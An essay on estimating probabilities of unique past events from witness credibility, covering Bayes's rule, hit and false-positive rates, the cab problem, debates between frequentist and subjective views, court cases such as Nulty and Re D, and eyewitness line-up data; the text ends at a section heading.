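# Assigning Probabilities to One-Off Events from Evidence about Witnesses' Credibility

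## The problem of events that happen only once

Courts, historians and intelligence analysts often have to decide whether something happened when their main evidence is that somebody says it did. Their conclusions are uncertain, and since the seventeenth century writers on probability have tried to express that uncertainty as a number. Such numbers are easiest to understand when events repeat. An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but a trial usually offers nothing similar to count. In *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, a paper that dates from 1999, David Schum (2013) describes the events at issue in most law cases as "singular, unique, or non-replicable". Nobody can repeat such an event to see how often it would happen, which leaves the question of what supports a probability for it.

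Schum addresses this problem by using evidence about each witness to judge how often the witness would report the event if it happened and how often the witness would report it if it did not. The inference from the report to the event is based on these two rates rather than on any count of the event itself.

Evidence about a witness's credibility can help people estimate the probability of an event that happens only once. Nobody can repeat a shooting, but people can find out where a witness stood, how dark the street was and how well anyone recognises a face at that distance. A juror must still judge how probable the event was before taking the witness's word into account. The approach also assumes that a single event can have a probability, which frequentists deny because they define probability as the frequency of an outcome in a long series.

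### Event, report and hypothesis

In an invented case, someone fired a shot in a street at night, and the police have charged a man with firing it. A shopkeeper testifies that the accused was in the street at the time. The event, E, is the accused's presence in the street. The report, E* (read "E-star"), is the shopkeeper's statement that he was there. The hypothesis, H, is that the accused fired the shot. The jurors know E* for certain because they heard it. They do not know whether E occurred, and they must eventually decide whether H is true.

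The star distinguishes testimony about an event from the event itself. *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (Schum and Martin, 1982) blamed much of the trouble in earlier studies of witness credibility on a failure to make this distinction. A juror who writes down "accused in the street" as an item of evidence has already decided to believe the shopkeeper, so the calculation leaves out any doubt about her eyesight, memory or honesty.

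Schum and Martin therefore treat the reasoning as a chain, which they call a cascaded inference. The juror goes from E* to E by assessing the shopkeeper's credibility, and from E to H by asking how strongly presence in the street bears on guilt. If the shopkeeper had seen only the accused's car, the chain would be longer, because the juror would also have to infer from the car's presence that the accused was there. Even if the shopkeeper were perfectly credible, her testimony would not prove guilt, since other people may have been in the street too. But if the crime required the culprit's presence, testimony from a perfectly credible witness that the accused was elsewhere at the time would rule out his guilt.

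### Odds and Bayes's rule

A probability is a number from 0 to 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), most scholars who apply probability to trials read this number as a degree of belief based on the evidence. The odds on an event are the probability that it happened divided by the probability that it did not. If the jurors put the probability that the accused was in the street at 0.2, based on everything except the shopkeeper's word, the odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again, in this case 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. This works because the event either happened or did not. It fails for the odds between two rival stories when a third story might be true.

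A conditional probability, written P(A|B), is the probability of A supposing that B is true. It equals the probability of A and B together divided by the probability of B. The order matters. When someone rolls a die, the probability of a two given an even number is 1/3, while the probability of an even number given a two is 1.

Two conditional probabilities describe the shopkeeper. Her hit rate, h, is P(E*|E), the probability that she reports the accused's presence if he was there. Her false-positive rate, f, is P(E*|not-E), the probability that she reports it if he was not. Let h be 0.8 and f be 0.2. What the jurors want is P(E|E*), the probability that he was there given that she says so, and they can reach it by comparing the two ways in which her report could have come about:

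- He was there and she reports it: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.
- He was not there and she reports it anyway: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

The two routes are equally probable, so the probability that he was there, given that she made the report, is 0.5.

The same comparison works for any numbers. By the definition of conditional probability, P(E and E*) is P(E*|E) × P(E), and P(not-E and E*) is P(E*|not-E) × P(not-E). Divide one by the other and the result is Bayes's rule in its odds form:

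P(E|E*) / P(not-E|E*) = [P(E*|E) / P(E*|not-E)] × [P(E) / P(not-E)]

or, in words, posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds. For the shopkeeper that is 1/1 = 4 × 1/4.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the hypothesis is E, and the ratio, h/f, is 4. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. Prior odds are the odds before a given item of evidence enters the calculation, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these terms suggest an order in time that need not exist. A juror may count the shopkeeper's report last even if she testified first.

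The ratio multiplies odds, not probabilities. Multiplying the jurors' 0.2 by 4 would give 0.8, which is much too high, and the same mistake with a prior of 0.5 would give a "probability" of 2. Schum's later essay, *Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence* (2005), loosely describes a likelihood ratio of 5 as raising a prior belief "by a factor of 5", which is correct only if the belief is stated as odds. The shopkeeper's ratio of 4 also does not apply to H. It measures the force of her report on whether the accused was in the street, and inferring from this that the accused fired the shot adds further uncertainty.

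### What the two rates describe

The terms "hit" and "false positive" come from signal detection theory, which psychologists borrowed from electrical engineering to study the limits of the senses. A subject listens for a faint tone against background noise and says whether it was there. *Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence* recounts that the useful innovation was to include trials with noise and no tone. Experimenters could then count how often subjects reported a tone when none was played, and so distinguish how well they heard from how readily they said yes. If a subject says yes every time, the hit rate and the false-positive rate are both 1, and experimenters can't tell from the answers whether a tone was played.

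The same separation applies to witnesses. Schum and Martin found that testimony from a poor observer who is strongly disinclined to give it can be as valuable as testimony from a sharp observer who is inclined to give it. For example, suppose the shopkeeper would report the accused's presence 40 per cent of the time when he was there and 10 per cent of the time when he was not. Her likelihood ratio is still 4, so her report moves the odds as far as before, even though she would fail to report him more often than not when he was there.

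Credibility here means h and f together. Schum prefers the word to "reliability", which properly describes a process that gives the same result when repeated, such as a radar gun reading or a blood test. But many other writers use "reliability" for witnesses too.

Ancillary evidence is evidence about other evidence. Suppose a neighbour testifies that the street lamp outside the shop was out that night. This bears on how well the shopkeeper could see, and so on what h and f a juror should assign to her, but not by itself on who fired the shot. Schum and Martin contrast such testimony with "main-frame" evidence, from which a chain of reasoning leads directly to the matter in dispute. In Schum's account, ancillary evidence is the only basis for the two rates where no statistics exist.

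One more definition matters when there is a second witness. Two reports are conditionally independent if, for a juror who already knows whether E happened, learning one report would not change the probability of the other. Such reports can still be related when the juror doesn't know whether E happened. *A defense of Columbo* (D'Agostini, 2010), a physicist's introduction to probabilistic reasoning, illustrates this with two kinds of box, one holding only white balls and the other holding one white ball and twelve black. Someone picks a box, draws a ball, puts it back, shakes the box and draws again. The first draw helps predict the second only for someone who doesn't know which kind of box it is. If the two kinds were equally likely at the start, the probability of white on the first draw is about 54 per cent. If the first ball is white, the probability of white on the second draw is about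 93 per cent, because the first result makes the all-white box much more likely.

Like the draws, witnesses' reports can be conditionally independent even if they tend to agree, as when two people both saw the accused because he was there. Suppose a second witness with the same rates, 0.8 and 0.2, also says he was in the street. If her report is conditionally independent of the shopkeeper's, it multiplies the odds by 4 again, from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1. If she is repeating what the shopkeeper told her, she would have said it whether or not he was there, so the odds stay at 1 to 1.

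### "80 per cent reliable"

People commonly describe a witness with a single figure, which is not enough. "80 per cent reliable" might mean that h is 0.8, which leaves the false-positive rate, f, unspecified. The table keeps the prior odds at 1 to 4 and varies only f.

| h | f | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Probability of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 1 to 3 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
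| 0.8 | 0.02 | 40 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 |

The probability that the report is true is not 0.8 in any of the three rows. The juror knows what the witness said and needs the probability that it is true. Neither h nor f is that probability, because both describe how likely the witness is to say something given the facts.

Not everyone accepts this meaning of "reliable". The dispute usually centres on the cab problem, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced. In a city where 85 per cent of the cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue, a cab is in a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness says it was blue. In the wording that *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* reproduces, the court tests the witness on a sample of cabs, half of each colour, and the witness identifies each colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. So h is 0.8 and f is 0.2, as with the shopkeeper. Most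 people put the probability that the cab was blue at about 0.8, but Bayes's rule gives 0.41.

Levin, in *A Misuse of Bayes's Theorem*, sided with most people. Levin argues that calling a witness right 80 per cent of the time ordinarily means that the cab is blue 80 per cent of the time when the witness says "blue". If so, the answer is the 80 per cent given in the problem, and there is nothing to calculate. Levin adds that a witness's reliability should not depend on how many blue cabs the city has, just as a marksman who hits the bull's-eye with 55 per cent of his shots does not become a better shot because the rest of his regiment improves.

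Sherry (2005), in *Bayes's Theorem and Reliability*, replied that "reliability" has two senses. The court's test measures how often the witness correctly names a colour that the tester already knows. The jurors do not know the colour of the cab in the accident, so they need the probability that this particular report is true.

Levin may well be right about ordinary speech, but the arithmetic supports Sherry. In the court's sample, which was half blue cabs and half green, 80 per cent of the witness's "blue" reports are correct. If the same witness saw cabs in the city's proportions, only 41 per cent of the "blue" reports would be correct, while about 96 per cent of the "green" ones would be. The witness's eyesight, h and f would all be unchanged. Levin rightly expects a personal trait to be stable, and those two rates are, but the probability that a report is true changes with the proportion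 of blue cabs.

An overall score has the same defect in another form. Sherry imagines a witness who recognises 50 per cent of blue cabs and 85 per cent of green ones. This witness would score about 80 per cent when tested on the city's mix of cabs, but 67.5 per cent when tested on equal numbers of each colour. The overall score also doesn't show the large difference between the two possible reports. A report of "blue" has a likelihood ratio of 3.3 (h = 0.5, f = 0.15), while a report of "green" has a ratio of only 1.7 (h = 0.85, f = 0.5).

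When a witness must name one of two colours, the false-positive rate for one colour is the witness's error rate on the other. Where there are many possible wrong answers, the false-positive rate for any one of them can be far smaller than the witness's general error rate. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, considers a fair lottery with 100 tickets and a witness who announces the winning number correctly with a probability of 0.75. If a ticket other than ticket 1 has won, the witness speaks falsely with a probability of 0.25 and has no known preference among the 99 false numbers. The probability that the witness falsely names ticket 1 is therefore 0.25/99, or 1 in 396. Since h is 0.75, the likelihood ratio for a report that ticket 1 won is 297.

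## What a probability for a single past event can mean

After the jurors take the shopkeeper's report into account, the probability that the accused was in the street is 0.5, although nothing they learn now can change whether he was there. There are two separate objections to this number, and answering one may not answer the other. Frequentists object that his presence there doesn't belong to a series of events, so there is no frequency for 0.5 to describe. Some judges object that the event is over, so it either happened or did not, and no percentage in between can apply to it.

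### Probability as a property of a series

In his 1940 address *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, the mathematician Richard von Mises treated probability as the science of mass phenomena, such as games of chance and death rates in large populations. Its basic object is the collective, an idealised infinite sequence of observations that meets two conditions. The relative frequency of each result must approach a limit. If a six turns up k times in the first n throws of a die, the probability of a six is the value that k/n approaches as n grows. The sequence must also be irregular, which means that the limit stays the same when members are selected by their position and the results before them. In the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, the relative frequency of ones approaches one half, but the sequence is not a collective because taking every second term gives only ones.

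On this definition, a single person has no individual probability of dying. Von Mises wrote that "probability of death" applies to a class, such as insured men of forty-one in a given country, and "has no meaning for us at all" when applied to one man, however much a doctor knows about his health. Mark Crovelli quotes this passage in order to dispute it in *On the Possibility of Assigning Probabilities to Singular Cases*. Yap defends von Mises's position in *Why Read "Probability, Statistics and Truth" by Richard von Mises Now* and recounts the example behind it. Of a group of men insured before they were forty, a fraction of 0.011 died in their forty-first year. Mr X belongs to this group, but also to a larger one that includes women and a smaller one that includes only married men, and each may have a different death rate. Von Mises called it "utter nonsense" to attach 0.011 to Mr X himself.

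In his 1940 address, von Mises refused to apply the theory to the question of whether Napoleon was a historical person or a solar myth, because no sequence of uniform observations contains that fact. He did not object to people calling such things probable in conversation, just as a physicist does not object to the everyday use of "energy". But the accused's presence in the street is the same kind of fact as Napoleon's existence, so von Mises would have refused to assign it a numerical probability too.

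The definition has its own problems. One is that nobody ever observes an infinite sequence, though von Mises replied that nobody ever meets an infinite straight line either, and geometry is still usable. *Probabilities Are Single-Case, or Nothing*, by the physicist D. M. Appleby, raises a harder problem. Suppose a coin came up heads half the time for longer than any universe is likely to last, and a quarter of the time for ever after. Its probability of heads would be a quarter by definition, although one half is the only figure that could matter to anyone. A frequentist will want to reply that coins don't change like that, because the probability stays the same from toss to toss, but this assumes that each single toss has a probability. Appleby's argument makes it hard to believe that frequentists do without single-case probabilities altogether, but it doesn't tell us what the probability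 is in Napoleon's case.

### Class probability and case probability

Richard's brother Ludwig, an economist, drew a different line, between class probability and case probability, in a chapter of *Human Action* that Mises Daily's *Uncertainty* reprints. In class probability, people know how a whole class behaves but nothing about an individual member except that it belongs to the class. For example, they may know that five of a lottery's ninety tickets will be drawn, but nothing more about any one ticket. In case probability, people know some of the factors that determine a particular event but not others. Ludwig placed human action under case probability, and he applied the idea to the past as well as the future. To him, the American presidential election of 1944 was "a class by itself" for both the forecaster and the historian.

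Ludwig von Mises was willing to call this second kind of judgment probability, but he denied that it can be expressed in numbers. In his view, if a man offers three dollars to one on Roosevelt, the odds reflect both his opinion and how much he likes to bet. Putting Roosevelt's chances at 9 to 1 is a metaphor that compares his position to holding 90 per cent of the tickets in a lottery.

The complaint about betting is fair, but the division between the two kinds of knowledge is less secure, because people often have both at once. Ludwig von Mises's own example of a doctor shows how the two blend into each other. The doctor gives a stranger with some illness odds of 7 to 3 for recovery, then 9 to 1 on learning that the patient is young and vigorous. Mises counts both estimates as class probability, since the doctor has only moved to a narrower class. But jurors can do something similar with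 part of a unique case. They may know how often people recognise a face at thirty metres in poor light, which is knowledge of a class, while knowing only a few of the circumstances that led the accused to go out that night.

### "Either it has or it has not"

The best-known statement of the judges' objection comes from a case about a fire at a recycling centre near Milton Keynes in April 2005. The council said that Michael Nulty, an electrical engineer who had been working there alone, had started it by dropping a cigarette end. His insurer blamed arcing from a disused cable that somebody had left live. The trial judge rejected a third suggestion, that an intruder was responsible, and thought arcing no more than a remote possibility. He found that the cigarette was the most probable of the three causes, though none was likely on its own.

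In *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013), the council's barrister proposed on appeal that a court faced with a closed list of causes should give each one a percentage and see whether any exceeded 50. Lord Justice Toulson called this "intrinsically unsound". He accepted that the chance of a future event may be expressed as a percentage, but called a percentage for a past event "illusory". Nobody can properly say that a past event has a 25 per cent chance of having happened, he reasoned: "Either it has or it has not." The other two judges agreed, but the court still upheld the finding against Nulty.

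The idea appears earlier in *McGregor on Damages* (2009), which quotes a judge who said of past events that there is "no question of chance or probability", and then immediately described the standard of proof as a balance of probabilities. Toulson also kept the comparison but gave up the numbers. On this account, the court gives the answer it thinks "more likely to be (more probably) the right answer".

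Statisticians were appalled by the Court of Appeal's reasoning. In *Court of Appeal bans Bayesian probability (and Sherlock Holmes)* (Understanding Uncertainty), David Spiegelhalter wrote that he would have to tell his postgraduates the court had declared the philosophy behind their course illegal. He added that, on the court's reasoning, nobody could speak of the probability that the baby Prince William and his wife were then expecting was a girl, since its sex was already fixed. *"No such thing as probability" in the Law?* (Probability and Law, 2013) made much the same complaint.

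One reader defended the court in a comment on Spiegelhalter's article, tracing Toulson's remark to an earlier House of Lords decision and to a rule about damages. Under that rule, a court that finds a past event more probable than not treats it as certain and does not reduce the damages to allow for remaining doubt. This is a sensible explanation of where the words came from, but the rule concerns what a court does after it has made a finding, and Toulson was rejecting a way of reaching one.

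An event that has already happened can still have a probability. Lord Leggatt (2023), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, imagines in his lecture *Some Questions of Proof and Probability* that he tosses two coins, lets them land out of sight and asks the audience for the probability that both are heads. Nobody has trouble answering 25 per cent, although the coins have already landed. Hunt and Mostyn (2019), in *Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding*, made the same point with one covered coin. The Chief Justice of Victoria, Niall (2025), in *Lessons in mathematics*, quotes a Royal Society definition that covers uncertain events "in the past, present or the future".

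The coin example does not answer Richard von Mises's objection, however. People know what to expect of a hidden coin because other people have tossed many coins. In a remark that Yap quotes, von Mises considered a cube that nobody has examined. Most people would guess that its centre of gravity is in the middle, and he thought they were relying on their experience of other cubes, not on their ignorance of this one. People have no comparable experience to draw on when judging where the accused was.

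Toulson was also right to worry about lists of causes. In an earlier case a ship, the *Popi M*, sank in calm seas. The trial judge thought it extremely improbable that a submarine had hit the ship, but he accepted that explanation because he had effectively ruled out the one the underwriters offered. The House of Lords held that the owners had not proved their case. Suppose, with invented figures, that the submarine had a probability of 0.2, the underwriters' explanation 0.05, and causes that nobody had identified 0.75. The submarine would be the more probable of the two explanations offered, but it would still probably be false. The mistake is to treat an incomplete list as complete, and writing down the numbers makes it easier to see.

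### Chance

The probability that the accused was present must measure something other than a frequency if it is to mean anything. One candidate is a propensity, the physical tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome. A fair die has a propensity of 1/6 to land on six at the next throw, and a radium atom has an even chance of decaying within 1,600 years. Unlike a limiting frequency, a propensity can belong to a single trial, so it would meet the frequentist's objection. Leggatt, following the philosopher Hugh Mellor, calls these probabilities chances.

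The chance of an event changes with time, because at any given moment everything that has already happened is settled. Once the night of the shooting is over, the accused either was in the street or was not, so the chance that he was there is now either 1 or 0. Leggatt concludes that Toulson was right about chances and wrong only in supposing that there is no other kind of probability.

The jurors want a probability that takes account of what the shopkeeper said months later, so they can't use an earlier chance. At noon that day the accused may have had a 1 per cent chance of being in the street at midnight, and her testimony can't change what that chance was, only what the jurors have reason to believe. Her hit rate, an h of 0.8, describes either her tendency before she spoke or how strongly a juror who supposed that he was there should have expected her to say so. It can't be a present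 chance, because she has now testified, and the chance that she reports his presence is therefore 1 whether or not he was there.

Once an event has happened, any remaining uncertainty about it is ignorance. Spiegelhalter describes a scale that runs from radioactive decay, which is inherently unpredictable, to the facts of a past shooting, which somebody may already know. A die that has landed under a cup belongs with the shooting. Its owner, who has looked, is certain of the result, but a friend who has not looked should still assign a probability of 1/6 to a six.

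### Degrees of belief and the sure-loss argument

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, separately proposed in the 1920s and 1930s that a probability is a person's degree of belief. Ramsey measured it by betting. In Leggatt's illustration, someone who will stake £4 on Manchester City for a £6 profit gives the team at least a 40 per cent probability of winning, because £4 is 40 per cent of the £10 that a winning bet returns. *Reconciliation of subjective probabilities and frequencies in forensic science* (Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues, 2018) quotes de Finetti's more provocative statement, "Probability does not exist", by which he meant that it does not exist in things. A probability always belongs to a person and depends on what that person knows at the time, and it can concern a past event as easily as a future one.

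Ludwig von Mises objected that a person's stake also reflects how much they enjoy betting. The usual remedy is to keep the stakes small and ask the person for a single price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the bet. Someone who enjoys betting would be happy to take either side, so they have no reason to raise or lower the price.

Betting prices can be tested without relying on any series of events. Suppose a juror would pay 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if the accused was in the street (E), and 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if he was not. If the juror buys both, he pays 1.20 and gets back 1, because exactly one bet wins, so he loses 0.20 whatever happened that night. If the two prices were 0.40 each, an opponent could buy both bets from the juror for 0.80 and collect 1, and the juror would again lose 0.20. Only prices that add up to 1 avoid a sure loss. With prices p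 for E and 1 − p for not-E, a juror who buys more bets on E than on not-E gains if E happened and loses if it did not, and no combination of the two bets loses in both cases.

Philosophers call this a Dutch book argument, and call a set of prices coherent if no combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The argument also applies to multiplying probabilities, where mistakes are easier to make. Hunt and Mostyn discuss *Re D*, a family case that Mostyn had decided. A nurse believed that someone had turned off a seriously ill child's oxygen. Either the nurse was mistaken, or a student nurse had turned it off by accident, or the mother had done it deliberately. The local authority's barrister wanted the judge to decide first whether anyone had turned it off. If the judge found that someone had, the barrister wanted him to treat that as certain and choose between the student nurse and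 the mother.

As an example, Mostyn assigned a probability of 0.55 to the oxygen having been turned off. If it had been, he put the probability that the student nurse did it at 0.60 and that the mother did it at 0.40. The proposed method would have led to a finding against the student nurse. But the overall probability that the student nurse turned it off is only 0.55 × 0.60, or 0.33, and the probability that the mother did is 0.55 × 0.40, or 0.22. The most likely possibility, at 0.45, was that nobody had touched the supply.

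If someone accepts the 0.55 and the 0.40 but prices the mother's guilt at 0.30 instead of 0.22, an opponent can guarantee them a loss with three bets. One bet is conditional, meaning both sides call it off if the oxygen was never turned off. The table gives the bettor's gain or loss on each bet.

| What happened | Buys, at 0.30, a bet that the mother did it | Sells, at 0.40, a bet on the mother that holds only if the oxygen was off | Sells, for 0.22, four tenths of a bet that the oxygen was off | Total |
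|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother turned it off | +0.70 | −0.60 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| The student nurse turned it off | −0.30 | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Nobody turned it off | −0.30 | 0 | +0.22 | −0.08 |

The loss is exactly the difference between 0.30 and 0.22. The calculation used no frequency of mothers or nurses, and the event was in the past. So the rules of probability can constrain judgments about a unique event, and applying them in *Re D* showed that a flawed method could have produced an unjust finding.

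Coherence alone doesn't determine which probabilities are right. A juror who assigns 0.99 to the accused being present and 0.01 to his being absent is as safe from a sure loss as one who assigns 0.6 and 0.4. Evidence may also be slow to bring jurors together. If one starts at 0.2 and another at 0.8, and both accept that the shopkeeper's report multiplies the odds by 4, they end at 0.5 and 0.94. Hunt and Mostyn accept that a judge needs principles beyond coherence, and look for them in the law's rules about evidence.

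### Bets that nobody can settle

Unlike a bet on a football match, which pays out on the day, a bet on where a man was one night years ago may never be settled, because the truth may never be known. A juror who knows this has no reason to worry about losing money by setting incoherent prices, and it is unclear what those prices would measure.

If the verdict settled the bet, the price would reflect what the jury is likely to decide rather than how likely it is that the accused was in the street. Calling the bet off unless proof emerges can also distort the price, because proof may be more likely to emerge if he was there than if he was not. Suppose the probability that he was there is 0.5. If he was, a photograph will surface one time in ten. If he was not, proof that he was elsewhere will surface one time in a hundred. A bet that he was there is then won with probability 0.05 and lost with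 probability 0.005, and is otherwise called off, so its fair price is 0.05 / 0.055, or about 0.91, rather than 0.5.

It is better to treat the bet as imaginary and ask what price would be fair if the truth were certain to come out. Nobody then loses any money, but the sure-loss argument keeps most of its logical force. A ticket on E and a ticket on not-E are together worth exactly 1. Someone who values them at 0.60 each has valued the pair at 1.20, which is a mistake even if nobody exploits it. This defence assumes that the value of the pair should equal the sum of the separate values. A determined critic could reject that assumption, but it is a modest one for small stakes.

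### What the evidence supports

On the subjective view, the juror who assigns 0.94 and the juror who assigns 0.5 may both be beyond criticism. Leggatt thinks this view is unsuitable for courts, because they have to reach conclusions that the evidence justifies, not merely report how strongly a judge believes something. He prefers a third conception, which he traces to John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), in which a probability measures how far a body of evidence supports a proposition. The probability that both of Leggatt's two coins are heads is 25 per cent for someone who has seen neither coin, and 50 per cent for someone who has seen that a particular one is heads. Both figures are right, because each is relative to the evidence that person has.

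Appleby uses a lottery to show why this is compatible with "either it has or it has not". Alice buys one ticket in a lottery with a million tickets, and it wins. She won, and she could not reasonably have expected to win. The first statement is about the lottery, and the second is about what someone with her information had reason to think. A juror who gives a probability of 0.5 that the accused was present is making a statement of the second kind, and it doesn't become false if a photograph later proves that he was.

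The weakness of the evidential view is that it offers no general way to find the number. Symmetry supplies a number for coins and lotteries, but Leggatt says there is no system for measuring how strongly the evidence supports most facts in a trial, although people can often say that one account is more probable, or much more probable, than another. He therefore accepts Toulson's word "illusory" for most percentages about past events, taking it to mean that they give a false appearance of precision. Keynes himself held that many probabilities have no numerical value.

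Keynes also observed, in a passage that Hunt and Mostyn quote, that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always adds to its "weight", the amount of evidence on which it rests. A probability alone does not show its weight, since two jurors may both say 0.5 when one has heard no evidence and the other has heard ten witnesses who divide evenly.

The subjective and evidential views differ less in practice than they seem to. Taroni and colleagues are subjectivists, but they insist that "subjective" does not mean "arbitrary", and they expect anyone who states a probability to base it on the available information. An evidentialist who cannot calculate the degree of support has to rely on someone's judgment of it. In the street case, the most defensible reading of 0.5 is the degree of belief that the jurors' evidence supports, given an h, an f and a prior they can give reasons for. Often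 they can defend only a range.

### Whether determinism matters

Crovelli defends single-case probabilities differently. On this account, people need probabilities only because they are uncertain. If every event has a cause, that uncertainty comes from ignorance of the causes and not from anything in the world. Probability must then be a measure of belief, and there is no reason to confine it to events that repeat. Crovelli argues that every event does have a cause, partly because people who act must assume that causes work in constant ways, and partly because von Mises's own method assumes it. Grouping a thousand throws of a die into one collective requires supposing that the same causes affected them all alike.

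Neither argument for determinism is strong. Planning and acting only require the world to be regular enough for plans to work most of the time, and it could be that regular without being deterministic. The atoms in a lump of radium decay with very steady frequencies even though, on the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing determines when a particular atom will decay.

Frequentism is compatible with determinism. Even if every death among the insured men had a sufficient cause, the proportion who died would still be 0.011, and von Mises could still define probability as a frequency of this kind.

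The conclusion doesn't depend on determinism either. Suppose nothing determined whether an atom in a locked laboratory decayed yesterday. The outcome is now settled and its chance is 0 or 1, but anyone who hasn't read the instrument is as ignorant as before. Crovelli quotes the statistician I. J. Good in support, but Good wrote that people can interpret every physical probability as a degree of belief whether or not they assume determinism. Determinism only rules out interpreting it as anything else. Taroni and colleagues also allow that nature may be fundamentally random, and ask what bearing that could have on a defendant's guilt.

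Crovelli's more practical argument concerns boxing. Bookmakers quote odds on fighters who may never have met, and Crovelli takes the bookmakers' survival as proof that the odds are accurate. This is weaker proof than it looks, because a bookmaker who sells equal numbers of bets on each boxer at 0.55 takes in 1.10 for every 1 paid out and profits whoever wins. The arrangement is the sure-loss example from the bookmaker's side. Checking the odds' accuracy would require comparing many of them with results, and other judgments about single events can be tested in the same way.

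### How frequencies inform a belief

Frequentists can accept all of this and still object that a number without a series may be coherent but arbitrary. Further throws can refute the claim that a die lands on six a quarter of the time, but learning whether the accused was there can't refute a juror's probability of 0.5 that he was. Yap compares probability to the length of a pipe, which people measure rather than assign. Yap also points out that frequencies obey the rules of probability automatically, while subjectivists have to impose those rules on belief. The sure-loss argument gives a reason to impose them but doesn't show that the resulting numbers aren't arbitrary.

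Frequencies can't give the probability that a defendant is guilty either. Taroni and colleagues quote the statistician Dennis Lindley, who asked which series of trials the frequency would come from. It might be the same trial with different juries, the same jury with different lawyers, or all Scottish trials, but none of these gives a useful frequency. A series may well exist for the witness's accuracy, though, because researchers can put many observers at the shopkeeper's distance from a man they know, in similar light, and count how many recognise him.

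De Finetti worked out how such a count should affect a degree of belief. His result applies when a person regards the trials as exchangeable, meaning that any two sequences of results that differ only in their order seem equally probable. To someone who regards the observers this way, it matters how many succeeded but not which ones. By Bayes's rule, the probability this person gives that the next observer will succeed then moves towards the observed frequency as the trials accumulate, unless the person had ruled out that frequency in advance.

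Suppose one juror begins by treating every possible success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k successes in n trials, this juror's probability that the next observer succeeds is (k + 1)/(n + 2). A sceptical juror begins by expecting one success in ten, as firmly as if that rate came from ten earlier trials. The sceptic's probability is (k + 1)/(n + 10).

| Observers tested | Successes | Juror with no initial view | Sceptical juror |
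|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The two jurors began far apart, but after a thousand trials they almost agree. Each has a degree of belief about one observer that is largely determined by the frequency, though neither has defined probability as a frequency. The calculation is the same if that observer has already looked, as long as the juror doesn't know the result.

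This answers the charge of arbitrariness where counts are available, but it applies to the shopkeeper only if a juror may regard her, that night, as one more observer in the series. If she is short-sighted or has a grudge against the accused, the juror has reason to depart from the observed rate, and no frequency determines by how much. Deciding which group she belongs with is the reference class problem, which von Mises raised about Mr X.

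## Measuring how often witnesses are right and wrong

To measure h and f, researchers need some trials in which the event happened and some in which it did not, and they must know which is which. Kafadar (2016) points out in *Statistical Issues and Reliability of Eyewitness Identification as a Forensic Tool* that in a real investigation the police have only the witness's answer. Most measurements therefore come from staged crimes and from tests in which forensic examiners compare samples whose origin the organisers know.

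### Staged crimes and line-ups

In a typical experiment, participants watch a video of a theft and later look at six photographs. Some see the culprit among five fillers, people who fit the culprit's description but had nothing to do with the crime. The others see a line-up in which an innocent suspect takes the culprit's place. Participants can pick someone or say that the culprit isn't there. E is the event that the suspect is the culprit, and E* is the event that the witness picks the suspect. The hit rate is the proportion of witnesses who pick the culprit when he is in the line-up.

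The false-positive rate is the proportion of witnesses who pick the suspect when the suspect is innocent. Picking a filler is also a mistake, but it is left out of the rate because the police know that the fillers are innocent and will not charge them. Wixted and Mickes (2018), in *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability*, give an example in which the culprit is absent and 6 per cent of witnesses pick the innocent suspect, 30 per cent pick a filler and 64 per cent pick nobody. The false-positive rate is therefore 6 per cent, not 36.

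Many experiments have no designated innocent suspect, so everyone in the culprit-absent line-up is a filler. Gronlund and Benjamin (2018), in *The new science of eyewitness memory*, describe the usual way to estimate how often an innocent suspect would be picked, which is to divide the number of mistaken picks by the number of fillers. If a six-person line-up is fair, meaning that an innocent suspect would not stand out, each person is equally likely to be picked by mistake, so the suspect's expected share of the mistaken picks is one sixth.

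Ayala, Smith and Wells ran an online experiment of this kind with 6,230 participants, who saw the culprit from simulated distances of 10 to 210 feet. Wixted and Mickes reanalysed the results in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (2025). The table uses their counts for the participants who saw all six photographs at once, of whom 1,390 had the culprit in their line-up and 1,383 did not.

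| Witness's response | Culprit present | Culprit absent | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the suspect, high confidence | 29.8% | 0.63% | 48 |
| Picks the suspect, medium confidence | 15.8% | 1.45% | 11 |
| Picks the suspect, low confidence | 18.8% | 4.68% | 4 |
| Picks a filler | 15.2% | 33.7% | 0.45 |
| Picks nobody | 20.4% | 59.5% | 0.34 |

When the culprit was absent, 560 of the 1,383 participants (40 per cent) picked somebody, and dividing that rate by six gives an f of about 0.07. Adding the first three rows for the culprit-present line-ups gives an h of 0.64, so an identification of the suspect has a likelihood ratio of about 9.5 if the witness's confidence is unknown. A witness who picks a filler or nobody, as in the last two rows, provides evidence that the suspect is innocent, and a police force that records only positive identifications loses that evidence.

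### Sensitivity and the criterion

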